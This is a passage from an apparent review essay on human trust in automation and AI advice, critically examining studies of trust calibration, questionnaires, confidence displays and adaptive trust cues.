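Missing feedback does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people learned the correct answer after every trial, but their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. (The paper's discussion mentions a decline in both groups, but its statistical tests found no change from block to block.) People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group did, even after it had become no more accurate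 than chance, so feedback may be less useful to people who have already formed an opinion of the aid.

### When trust and performance part ways

In Rittenberg's experiment, the group with the improving aid performed increasingly well even as its trust declined. Performance could have risen because the aid became more reliable, even if people didn't rely on it more. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone, and who defers to the aid in half of their disagreements, will be right 57.5% of the time with a 50% reliable aid and 82.5% of the time with a perfect one.

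In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people answered first, saw the aid's recommendation and then answered again. The study measured how often they switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Switching rose by about two percentage points per block in the group whose aid was improving and fell by about three in the group whose aid was getting worse, while reported trust stayed flat in both. Neither trend in switching was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. So people seem to have adjusted their behaviour slightly as the aid's reliability changed, without reporting a change in trust.

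Rittenberg and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 49 new participants began with an aid that was 70% reliable. Its reliability rose to 80%, then 90%, and then 100% for the last 150 trials. This time trust rose while the aid was improving and then levelled off, as calibrated trust should. But participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout, so in the last 150 trials it was at least 15 percentage points lower than if they had copied the aid.

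These participants had better-calibrated trust than the group that started at 50%, but this did not help them exploit a perfect aid. Their trust, though rising, may still have been too low, and better calibration might have led them to copy the aid. The researchers also recruited this group separately, so it may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

A more direct attempt to improve calibration also had mixed results. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) tested cues that prompted people to reconsider their trust in simulated drones. When the drone's reliability dropped sharply, the cues helped people tell when to use it but did not improve their overall accuracy.

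Calibrated trust may not improve performance, but a weak correlation between the two is not enough to show that. In theory, trust affects performance indirectly, by affecting reliance. If each of these two links had a correlation of 0.4, which is respectable in psychology, and calibration affected performance in no other way, the correlation between calibration and performance would be only 0.16. Calibration would then explain less than 3% of the variation in performance, and a small study would probably miss an effect of that size.

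A better reason to doubt a strict version of the theory is that people sometimes need to trust an aid more than its record justifies. Someone who gives up on an aid after a bad start stops collecting evidence about it, and trying it again may be the only way to discover that it has improved. Constantly adjusting trust also takes attention, which has no benefit when the best decision would be the same anyway, as it was with an aid that is always 80% to 95% reliable.

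### Clinicians who doubted bad advice and took it

Besides trusting an aid as a whole, a person can trust one of its recommendations more than another. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured this second kind of trust in 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, along with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each patient. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

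Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether the recommendation was correct only after doing both. They gained ten points for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one.

Even before this feedback, they rated their trust in incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than their trust in correct ones. Every participant saw four correct recommendations followed by an incorrect one. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth. The AI had made no errors until then, so participants must have been reacting to the fifth case and the advice on it.

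Yet participants accepted half of the 748 incorrect recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. (These figures count a decision as a rejection if the participant didn't record it in time. Without those 50 decisions, participants accepted 52% of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.) Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily reject bad advice even when they trust it less.

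That conclusion is fair, but the ratings and the decisions agree better than the headline figures suggest. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical nurse's trust in a wrong recommendation on an easier case was about 4.0, the middle of the scale. It isn't surprising that half of people take advice they are unsure about. Nurses also accepted correct advice 84% of the time and incorrect advice 50% of the time, so both the ratings and the decisions show that they could partly tell good advice from bad.

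To demonstrate a real gap between trust and behaviour, the researchers would have to show that individual participants accepted advice they had rated as untrustworthy. They acknowledge that they did not test this. They also asked for the decision before the ratings, on the same screen, so some participants may have chosen ratings to fit that decision. That would make trust and behaviour seem more closely matched than they are. Among Army aviators, stated trust did not predict whether they used their automation.

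The clinicians' results suggest why calibrating trust to an aid's overall reliability might do little for performance. This AI was right 48% of the time. A participant who knew that figure but could not tell good recommendations from bad ones would do best to reject them all, and would be right in 52% of cases. The actual participants were right in 66% of cases because they could sometimes recognise a bad recommendation. They benefited from varying their trust with the quality of each recommendation, which a single rating of the whole system can't capture.

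The study is small, and its participants reported their own credentials and treated no real patients. An AI that is wrong more often than right is also unusual. Each set of cases appeared in a fixed order, so some of the difference in trust may have come from the particular cases or their position. Trust declined over the 21 cases in one set but not in the other, although both contained the same number of errors.

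An exploratory analysis also found that the gap between participants' trust in correct advice and their trust in incorrect advice was smaller on cases they considered difficult. The gap was larger for participants with more than ten years' experience. The researchers treat both results as ideas for further research, but the first would be a problem for designers of aids if it holds up, because people most need advice on difficult cases.

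## Army aviators whose stated trust did not predict their use of automation

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, which help to predict behaviour only if people who report more trust also use a machine more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. The aviators reported how much they trusted automation in general and how much they trusted the simulator's automation. Neither answer predicted how much they used the simulator's automation.

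### Four tasks at once

In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, handle communications, manage resources and monitor a system at the same time. Automation was available for every task. An aviator could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers call delegation, or accept an on-screen prompt that appeared when performance dropped, which they call compliance. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

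Before the trials, the aviators answered a six-statement questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-statement checklist on their trust in the system. Aviators with a higher propensity to trust also reported more trust in the system, but neither score predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough, which seems reasonable for someone with four tasks to do.

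How often aviators switched the automation on unprompted varied widely by task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, they did so 59 times for resource management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for system monitoring. Workload predicted whether they accepted prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted one and 15.9 when they did not.

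Each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score about one point higher. This is only a correlation, since the aviators chose when to use the automation, but it probably had some effect on the score because it did part of the work.

But using the automation was not associated with lower workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring the automation after switching it on. The aviators may also have used it most when they were busiest, which would hide any reduction in workload.

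### How much 17 people can show

The sample of 17 people is too small to establish the gap between belief and behaviour that Ranes and colleagues infer from it. At that size, a correlation between a trait and a behaviour is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.48. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from −0.48 to 0.48. For the links between trust and use, the researchers report only p-values, so readers can't tell how large the observed relationships were.

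The significant link between the two trust questionnaires only just passed the same threshold. It is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78. The study therefore doesn't show that propensity to trust is more closely related to trust in the system than to use of it.

The results for tasks and workload are better supported. Each aviator did four tasks in four trials, so the researchers had 272 observations for comparing situations but only 17 people to compare with one another. The situation would therefore probably have looked more important than the person even if both mattered equally.

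Larger bodies of evidence do suggest that trust and use are only weakly related. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation. An earlier version of the review appears in the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). The 25 correlations in that version average 0.15, so trust would explain about 2% of the variation in use. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from an experiment with six people.

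If the true correlation is 0.15, a study of 17 people would detect it less than one time in ten, and a study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The aviators' result therefore fits a weak relationship but is little evidence for one.

The review also found that when automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Researchers who use a rise in reported trust to predict how much more people will use a machine are therefore likely to overestimate the change.

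### Students who could leave a diagnosis to a machine

A larger study gives better evidence about individual differences. For the doctoral thesis *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019), 244 students looked at 100 photographs of skin, 48 of which showed cancer. They either diagnosed each photograph themselves or left it to an automated aid, without seeing the aid's answer first, and then learned the correct diagnosis. The aid was right 60% of the time, about as often as untrained people had been with the same images, but the students had to discover this.

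Students who were more confident in their general ability to cope, and those who believed that their own actions determine what happens to them, reported more trust in automation. Together these two characteristics explained 9% of the variation in one of the trust scores. But none of the personality traits that Hass measured predicted how often students used the aid. The strongest correlation was −0.09, for neuroticism, and with 244 people the true value is unlikely to be stronger than about −0.22. The thesis therefore rules out moderate effects of these traits in this task, which the aviator study cannot do.

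Stated trust predicted use weakly if students reported it before the task and much better if they reported it afterwards.

| What students reported | Correlation with use of the aid |
|---|---|
| Trust in automation, from the older complacency scale | 0.16 |
| Trust in this aid, after five practice images | 0.14 |
| Trust in this aid, after the task | 0.62 |
| Confidence in their own performance, after the task (two questions) | −0.43 and −0.36 |
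| Desire to master the task, after the task | −0.61 |

The correlation of 0.62 doesn't show that trust caused use. Students who had left many images to the aid may have come to trust it, or may have wanted their answers to fit what they had done. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people want to trust the things they depend on.

Hass's explanation of the results has the same problem. Hass concludes that initial trust influenced use through students' confidence in the aid and their desire to master the task. But students answered the questions about confidence and mastery only after making all 100 choices, so their choices could have shaped their answers. A student who had judged most of the images by hand might well say afterwards that they had wanted to master the task.

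Students used the aid for just over a third of the images. Hass regards them as somewhat resistant to it, arguing that they should have used it for the 56 images that untrained people had judged correctly less than 60% of the time. However, the students were right on 67% of the images they judged themselves, which was better than the aid's overall accuracy. They may have chosen to judge the images they found easy, or learned from the feedback. Either way, the low rate of use is weak evidence that they trusted the aid too little.

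### Self-confidence, workload and choice

People choose between using automation and doing a task by hand, so their confidence in themselves should matter as well as their trust in the machine. Lee and Moray proposed in the 1990s that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. By this rule, an operator who rates their trust at 8 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 9 would work by hand, while one who rates their trust at 5 and their self-confidence at 3 would use the automation, despite trusting it less.

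Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In one, 150 students matched package barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. They could choose to use an automated alert that told them when a truck was full and was right about 86% of the time. Students whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence were more likely to choose the alert. Harder barcodes reduced students' accuracy on the packages from 93% to 81% but did not make them more likely to choose the alert, perhaps because their confidence in dispatching trucks hadn't changed.

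In another experiment, students detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Patton then changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and found that perceived workload influenced use. An operator who overestimates their own ability may therefore refuse help on a task that has become too hard. In the truck experiment, though, students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice.

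Self-confidence can't fully explain why trust predicts use so weakly. If use depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied independently and by the same amount, trust alone would still correlate with use at about 0.7. The average correlation in Patton's review is 0.15, so other influences or poor measurement must account for much of the difference.

One such influence is the lack of a real choice. An aviator who is falling behind on four tasks may accept help from automation they don't trust because the alternative is to neglect a task. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's view that trust is less closely related to use when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping. Trust also predicts little about differences in use when nearly everyone makes the same choice, as the aviators did with resource management.

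This explanation doesn't fit the skin-cancer task, in which students judged one image at a time and had no other task to attend to. A more likely reason is that their trust changed. Average trust in the aid fell from 21.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 6 to 30, and ratings before and after the task correlated at only 0.35. A student's initial rating was probably out of date for most of the 100 choices.

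Trust may be more closely related to checking than to use. In the few studies Patton found that used eye tracking or similar records, people who trusted automation more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31). That fits the research on complacency, but the correlation comes from only 41 people.

### What the most common questionnaire asks

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the checklist that the aviators filled in after each trial in 2000. According to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, it is by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements are positive, for example that the system is dependable, has integrity or is familiar to the respondent. The other five are negative, for example that the system is deceptive or "behaves in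 an underhanded manner".

Some of these statements suit a dishonest colleague better than a program that tracks a target. Familiarity isn't the same as trust, since a person can be very familiar with a machine that keeps breaking down. The checklist also doesn't measure whether the respondent could do the task better by hand, which strongly affects the decision to use automation.

The checklist also produces a single score for the whole system, while the aviators made a separate decision about each task. An aviator who trusted the automation for tracking but not for communications would get a middling score that predicted neither decision. The students rated statements more closely tied to use after the skin-cancer task, such as "I can depend on the automation", which almost describes what a frequent user had just done.

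In the skin-cancer task, the checklist had a correlation of only 0.06 with use, but this is poor evidence against the checklist because it may reflect a scoring error. In Hass's earlier study of 349 similar students, the average score was 55, and scores had correlations of 0.42 and 0.66 with two other measures of trust in automation. Among the 244 students, the average was 43 and the corresponding correlations were close to zero. We would expect these differences if the negative statements had been added to the total without being reversed, so that students gained points for being suspicious.

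### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Researchers who reverse the ratings of the negative statements and add up all 12 ratings assume that distrust is low trust. Jian and colleagues had good reason to think so, because they found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues tested the assumption with 1,485 Americans, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two machines performed well and the other badly. Participants completed the checklist after each video, with "AI" in place of "system". The bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

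A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. A common index of misfit fell from 0.157 to 0.103, but the researchers wanted it below 0.06. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95.

Even the correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust is probably too strong for research on individual differences, because it combines people who saw a good machine with people who saw a bad one, and the bad machine lowered trust and raised distrust in almost everyone. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Many of them must have had little trust in the machine without being especially suspicious of it, or some trust along with some suspicion.

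Trust scores also correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust scores did (−0.17). If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations should have been about the same size.

The wording of the statements could explain part of this. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and some people misread negative statements or agree with whatever they read. Either habit would make trust and distrust look less like opposites than they are. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that theory supports the distinction. A better test would add statements such as "I am not confident in the AI". If the answers followed the same pattern as those to the distrust statements, the second factor would reflect negative wording, but if they lined up with the answers to the trust statements, it would reflect distrust.

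Scharowski and colleagues also give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. That person could have high trust in the chatbot for one task and low trust for another, which doesn't require two separate attitudes. A clearer example would be a pilot who believes an autopilot is competent but worries that it will do something harmful without warning.

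Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, which takes no extra work and is sensible even if wording explains some of the difference. Ranes and colleagues used a single total score for the aviators. If wariness makes people switch automation off but confidence does little to make them switch it on, that total could hide a real link between wariness and use. Scharowski and colleagues did not test this because their participants only watched videos.

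Newer questionnaires divide trust in other ways. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) introduces a scale that covers both the practical and relational sides of trust, and groups users by their combination of trust in the AI's competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tested an 11-statement scale from 2023 and found two factors, competence and "human-like trust". The second combines benevolence and integrity, which respondents barely distinguished (their correlation was 0.97).

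Separating competence from benevolence could help predict use, because an aviator deciding whether to hand over tracking needs to know how well the automation tracks, and benevolence has no bearing on that. But factors that fit people's answers may not predict what they do. To test this, researchers would have to ask about each automated task separately, before people decide whether to hand it over, and also ask how well people think they would do the task themselves.

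## Displays of machine confidence and other designs for appropriate reliance

The clinicians benefited from sometimes recognising a bad recommendation. Designers can try to help people do this by making an aid display its confidence, an estimate of the chance that a particular recommendation is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested such a display on 184 people.

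Participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles (50%), while people in a pilot test had solved about 26% alone. The label was a good guide on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and "medium" on the other five.

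The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points when the label was a good guide and by 2 points when it was misleading. Fregosi and colleagues write these gains as 20% and 2%, but a 20-point gain would take someone from the pilot average of 26% to 46%, a relative improvement of 77%.

This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but weaker evidence about what a dependable display would do. Every participant saw both kinds of label mixed together, so a high or low label correctly indicated whether the advice was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles. Participants therefore had no chance to get used to a dependable display. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and a set with more correct advice would produce larger gains whatever the labels, since wrong advice can hardly improve scores.

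The confidence labels seemed to change how people treated advice of the same quality. On the researchers' index of rejecting correct advice, where higher is worse, participants scored 0.54 when the advice was labeled high confidence and 6.29 when it was labeled low confidence. On the index of following wrong advice, they scored 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low.

### What a score for each case adds

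People can't tell from an overall reliability figure which recommendations to doubt. In the earlier example, a person who was right in 75 of 100 cases did best by always following an aid that was right in 85. Now suppose the aid shows 97% confidence in 60 of the cases and 67% in the other 40, and that both figures are accurate. If the person is equally accurate in both groups, they should follow the aid in the 60 and decide the 40 themselves. They can then expect 58.2 + 30 = 88.2 correct answers.

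The gain disappears if the person and the aid find the same cases hard. A person who is right in 85% of the first group and 60% of the second still averages 75%, but should now follow the aid everywhere. The scores are as accurate as before, but they don't change any decision. This may be why participants in Bartlett and McCarley's colour task gained nothing from the number displayed with each answer. That aid was right 93% of the time, so there may have been few cases in which participants could have done better without it.

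It would also explain a pattern that Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. They cite evidence that confidence scores are a simple and effective way to calibrate trust, but also evidence that the scores do not necessarily improve decisions.

### Scores that are too high or too low

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, so that 80% of the recommendations with a score of 80% are correct. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the person. Even a well-calibrated aid will make some errors with high confidence, so a single confident error doesn't prove that its scores are poorly calibrated.

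*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 126 people. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They were right on 65% of the photographs without help, and the simulated AI was right on 70%. Each participant used only one version of the AI, with confidence scores that averaged 60%, 70% or 80%.

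In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told participants at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

| Average confidence score | Warning and feedback | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
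| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Judging by these gains, people with accurate scores reached about 77%, better than they or the AI did alone. People with inaccurate scores and no warning reached about 72%, so an error of ten points in the average score lowered their accuracy by roughly five points.

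In the first experiment, only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive trust in the scores, but the ten practice photographs gave participants very little evidence of the AI's calibration. Even someone who knew all ten answers would have seen the AI get seven right when its scores implied eight.

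In the second experiment, about three-quarters of participants recognised the problem, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Among users of the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback reduced misuse and increased disuse. These users also trusted the accuracy of the AI's answers less than their counterparts in the first experiment did, although the AI was still right 70% of the time.

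The wording of the warning may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, the researchers gave the example of an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the actual gap was ten. A person who was right 65% of the time alone should still follow the AI if they took ten points off its average score of 80%, leaving 70%, but not if they took off 20, leaving 60%.

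This doesn't explain the users of the underconfident AI, though. They read a similar example, which should have led them to add 20 points to the AI's confidence scores and follow it more, but their disuse rate barely changed. They seem to have assumed that if the scores were wrong, the answers were too. A developer who knows that an aid's scores are ten points too high would therefore do better to correct the scores than to warn people about them.

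### Pharmacists with and without a histogram

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed display on 30 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists compared images of filled medicine bottles with reference images, helped by an AI that was right about 82 of 100 bottles. The AI made 50 predictions for each bottle, and half of the pharmacists saw a histogram of the resulting probabilities. After each bottle, all the pharmacists learned whether the pharmacy had filled it correctly, then rated their trust in the AI.

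By the end, pharmacists with the histogram trusted the AI more (p = 0.04), but this p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an increase. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Averaged over all 100 bottles, trust was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The histogram had a clearer effect on how much trust changed from one bottle to the next. With it, trust rose more when the AI approved a correctly filled bottle and fell more when the AI approved a wrongly filled one. Oddly, when the AI correctly rejected a wrongly filled bottle, trust fell among pharmacists who saw the histogram and rose among the others.

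This drop in trust may have been partly sensible, although it looks like a mistake. For 16 of the 22 correct rejections, the histogram had a wide spread, meaning the AI was uncertain. Only 22 of the AI's 38 rejections were right (58%), compared with 60 of its 62 approvals (97%), so pharmacists who became warier when they saw a wide spread were responding to a real difference in accuracy.

The two wrong approvals are the errors that could harm a patient, and the histogram seems to have shown high certainty for them. A display like this can't protect people from errors the machine makes with confidence. Kim and colleagues did not analyse the pharmacists' accuracy or speed, so it is unclear whether the higher trust at the end came with better checking.

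### Telling people about an aid's limitations

A designer can also describe an aid's weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this on 418 members of the British public, who each viewed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and an image highlighting the areas that most influenced the prediction.

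Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's work. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two uncertain ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's prediction.

Only this disclosure had a reliable effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but not their overall trust in the system once the analysis accounted for existing differences between the groups, such as propensity to trust. Whether the examples were confident or uncertain made no difference. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

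The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read. Which of the five sets of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in the AI's predictions and its measured performance. What they had read explained only another 3%.

However, much of that 31% may be an artefact. If everyone rates every prediction at 70, and the AI is right 70% of the time in one set of cases and 50% in another, ratings in the second set will be 20 points off even though nobody has noticed a difference. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, close to the 5% that the introductory material added. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experience matters much more than a briefing.

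A briefing may work better if it names conditions that people can observe. In the baggage-screening research, people who blamed errors on the situation were more sensitive to changes in reliability. But in the soldier experiments, a general explanation of why an aid errs raised trust whether or not that trust was warranted.

### What language models know and what their users think

Language models usually answer in prose without a confidence score, although they calculate probabilities for possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' impressions. Across several experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

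The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For example, if half of the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. Users' estimates had a larger error than the models' own probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated how often the models were right.

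Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have rated it too highly.

A model that is right 60% of the time could achieve a low calibration error by attaching "60%" to every answer, but that score wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but users' estimates scored only about 0.59 or 0.60.

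In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with words such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Users were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues kept only responses whose wording matched the model's probability, users' calibration and discrimination both improved. This was a simulation based on selected data, not a test of a model that adjusts its wording, but it suggests that accurate wording can convey some of the information a confidence score would.

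Better estimates might not have led to better answers, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subject to do better than the model, so a low-confidence answer would have been useful mainly as a reason to look the question up.

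### A cue that responds to what people do

People can ignore a score that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested a cue that appears only when someone seems to be relying on a machine too much or too little. Their method uses three probabilities:

- *P*(auto) is the chance that the machine will do a task correctly.
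- *P*(man) is the chance that the person will do it correctly by hand.
- *P*(trust) is the person's own estimate of *P*(auto).

They define over-trust as *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto), meaning that the person thinks the machine is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. Under-trust is the reverse, *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto). These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. Someone who is right 75% of the time and thinks an 85% reliable machine is 95% reliable does not count as over-trusting it, because using the machine is still the right choice.

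*P*(trust) is hard to measure directly, so the method infers it from what the person does. Someone who leaves a task to the machine presumably thinks the machine is more likely to succeed, and someone who does it by hand presumably thinks the opposite. At each decision, the program follows these steps:

1. It estimates *P*(auto) and *P*(man) under the current conditions.
2. It marks the choice as over-trust if the person chose the machine and *P*(man) is higher, or as under-trust if the person chose to work by hand and *P*(auto) is higher.
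3. From the third decision onwards, if it has just marked a choice, it checks whether either of the previous two choices has the same mark.
4. If so, it displays the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

One poor choice is therefore not enough to trigger the message, but two of the same kind within three decisions are.

In an online experiment, 70 people used a simulated drone to inspect 24 stretches of road for potholes. For each stretch, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate test, people inspecting the images themselves were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm. The weather changed after every eight inspections, and an indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

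| Weather, in order | Manual choices without cues | Manual choices with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 23% | 19% |
| Storm | 28% | 50% |
| Good | 26% | 22% |
| | | |
| Storm | 46% | 45% |
| Good | 32% | 22% |
| Storm | 63% | 71% |

Among people who began in good weather, those who saw no cues hardly reacted to the storm, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. Those who saw cues inspected half of the stretches by hand. Based on the success rates above, that would raise accuracy in the storm from about 58% to 65%. Always working by hand would have given 79%, so the cues made up only about a third of the shortfall.

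The cues could help much less in good weather. Among people who began in a storm, they were associated with a drop in manual choices from 32% to 22%, but this would improve accuracy by only about half a percentage point because people were nearly as accurate as the drone. The researchers also tested for changes within each group instead of directly comparing people with and without cues, so the evidence for these smaller differences is weak.

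Okamura and Yamada conclude that cues work better than continuously displaying a machine's reliability. They argue that people who have settled into a choice receive no new evidence to change their minds, and that a cue can interrupt the routine. But the cue also told participants that the other option was probably better, which the reliability indicator did not. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same advice at the start of every storm, regardless of what people had chosen.

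The method also depends on good estimates of *P*(auto) and *P*(man). In the experiment, the weather determined both, but a machine with a faulty sensor may not detect that its reliability has dropped. An average for *P*(man) will produce bad advice for people much better or worse than average. Some people may accept a slightly higher risk of error in exchange for less work, so Okamura and Yamada suggest comparing the expected value of each option instead of its chance of success.

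### Adapting to personality or to behaviour

People's traits predict too little for an aid to adapt to them before use, although doing so would avoid waiting for a pattern of poor choices. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people check an AI that flagged abusive comments and explained its decisions. They tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were related to people's engagement, understanding and trust. Only age and openness to experience were, and only to how well people actually understood the system. The researchers question whether explanations should be tailored to such characteristics.

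*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that older people and people high in openness were less likely to follow an AI's advice. But the effect of age was small, about 0.36 percentage points per year. People's confidence in their initial decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, had an effect of 0.49 percentage points per unit. A 20-point difference in confidence on one decision therefore has about the same effect as a 27-year difference in age.

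Knowing a user's score on a trait would help a designer only a little. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with reliance, stronger than any Hass found for personality, and both follow a bell curve. If the designer used the trait to divide people into likely heavy and light users, the division would be right for about 56% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The other 44% would get the design meant for the other group.

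Knowledge about AI does not seem to be a much better guide than personality. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people discussed a decision with a conversational AI, and those who knew more about AI were modestly more likely to move away from experts' advice and towards the AI's. Tailoring the conversation to the person made little difference. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving the experts' advice to rejecting it.

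Current trust is a more promising basis for adaptation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors making diagnoses and members of the public answering science questions to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

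These ratings may have predicted behaviour better than the aviators' ratings did because participants gave them only one decision earlier and for a single task. Participants had also just learned whether the AI had been right.

Srinivasan and Thomason then made the AI adjust its explanations to the ratings. When trust was low, it gave reasons for its recommendation, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several settings, each with only 20 or 30 people per condition. Making people pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but this did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

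Few people would rate their trust after every decision at work, so the AI would have to infer it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from people's interactions with the AI, but none was accurate enough. Okamura and Yamada's method doesn't need trust ratings because it responds to people's choices.

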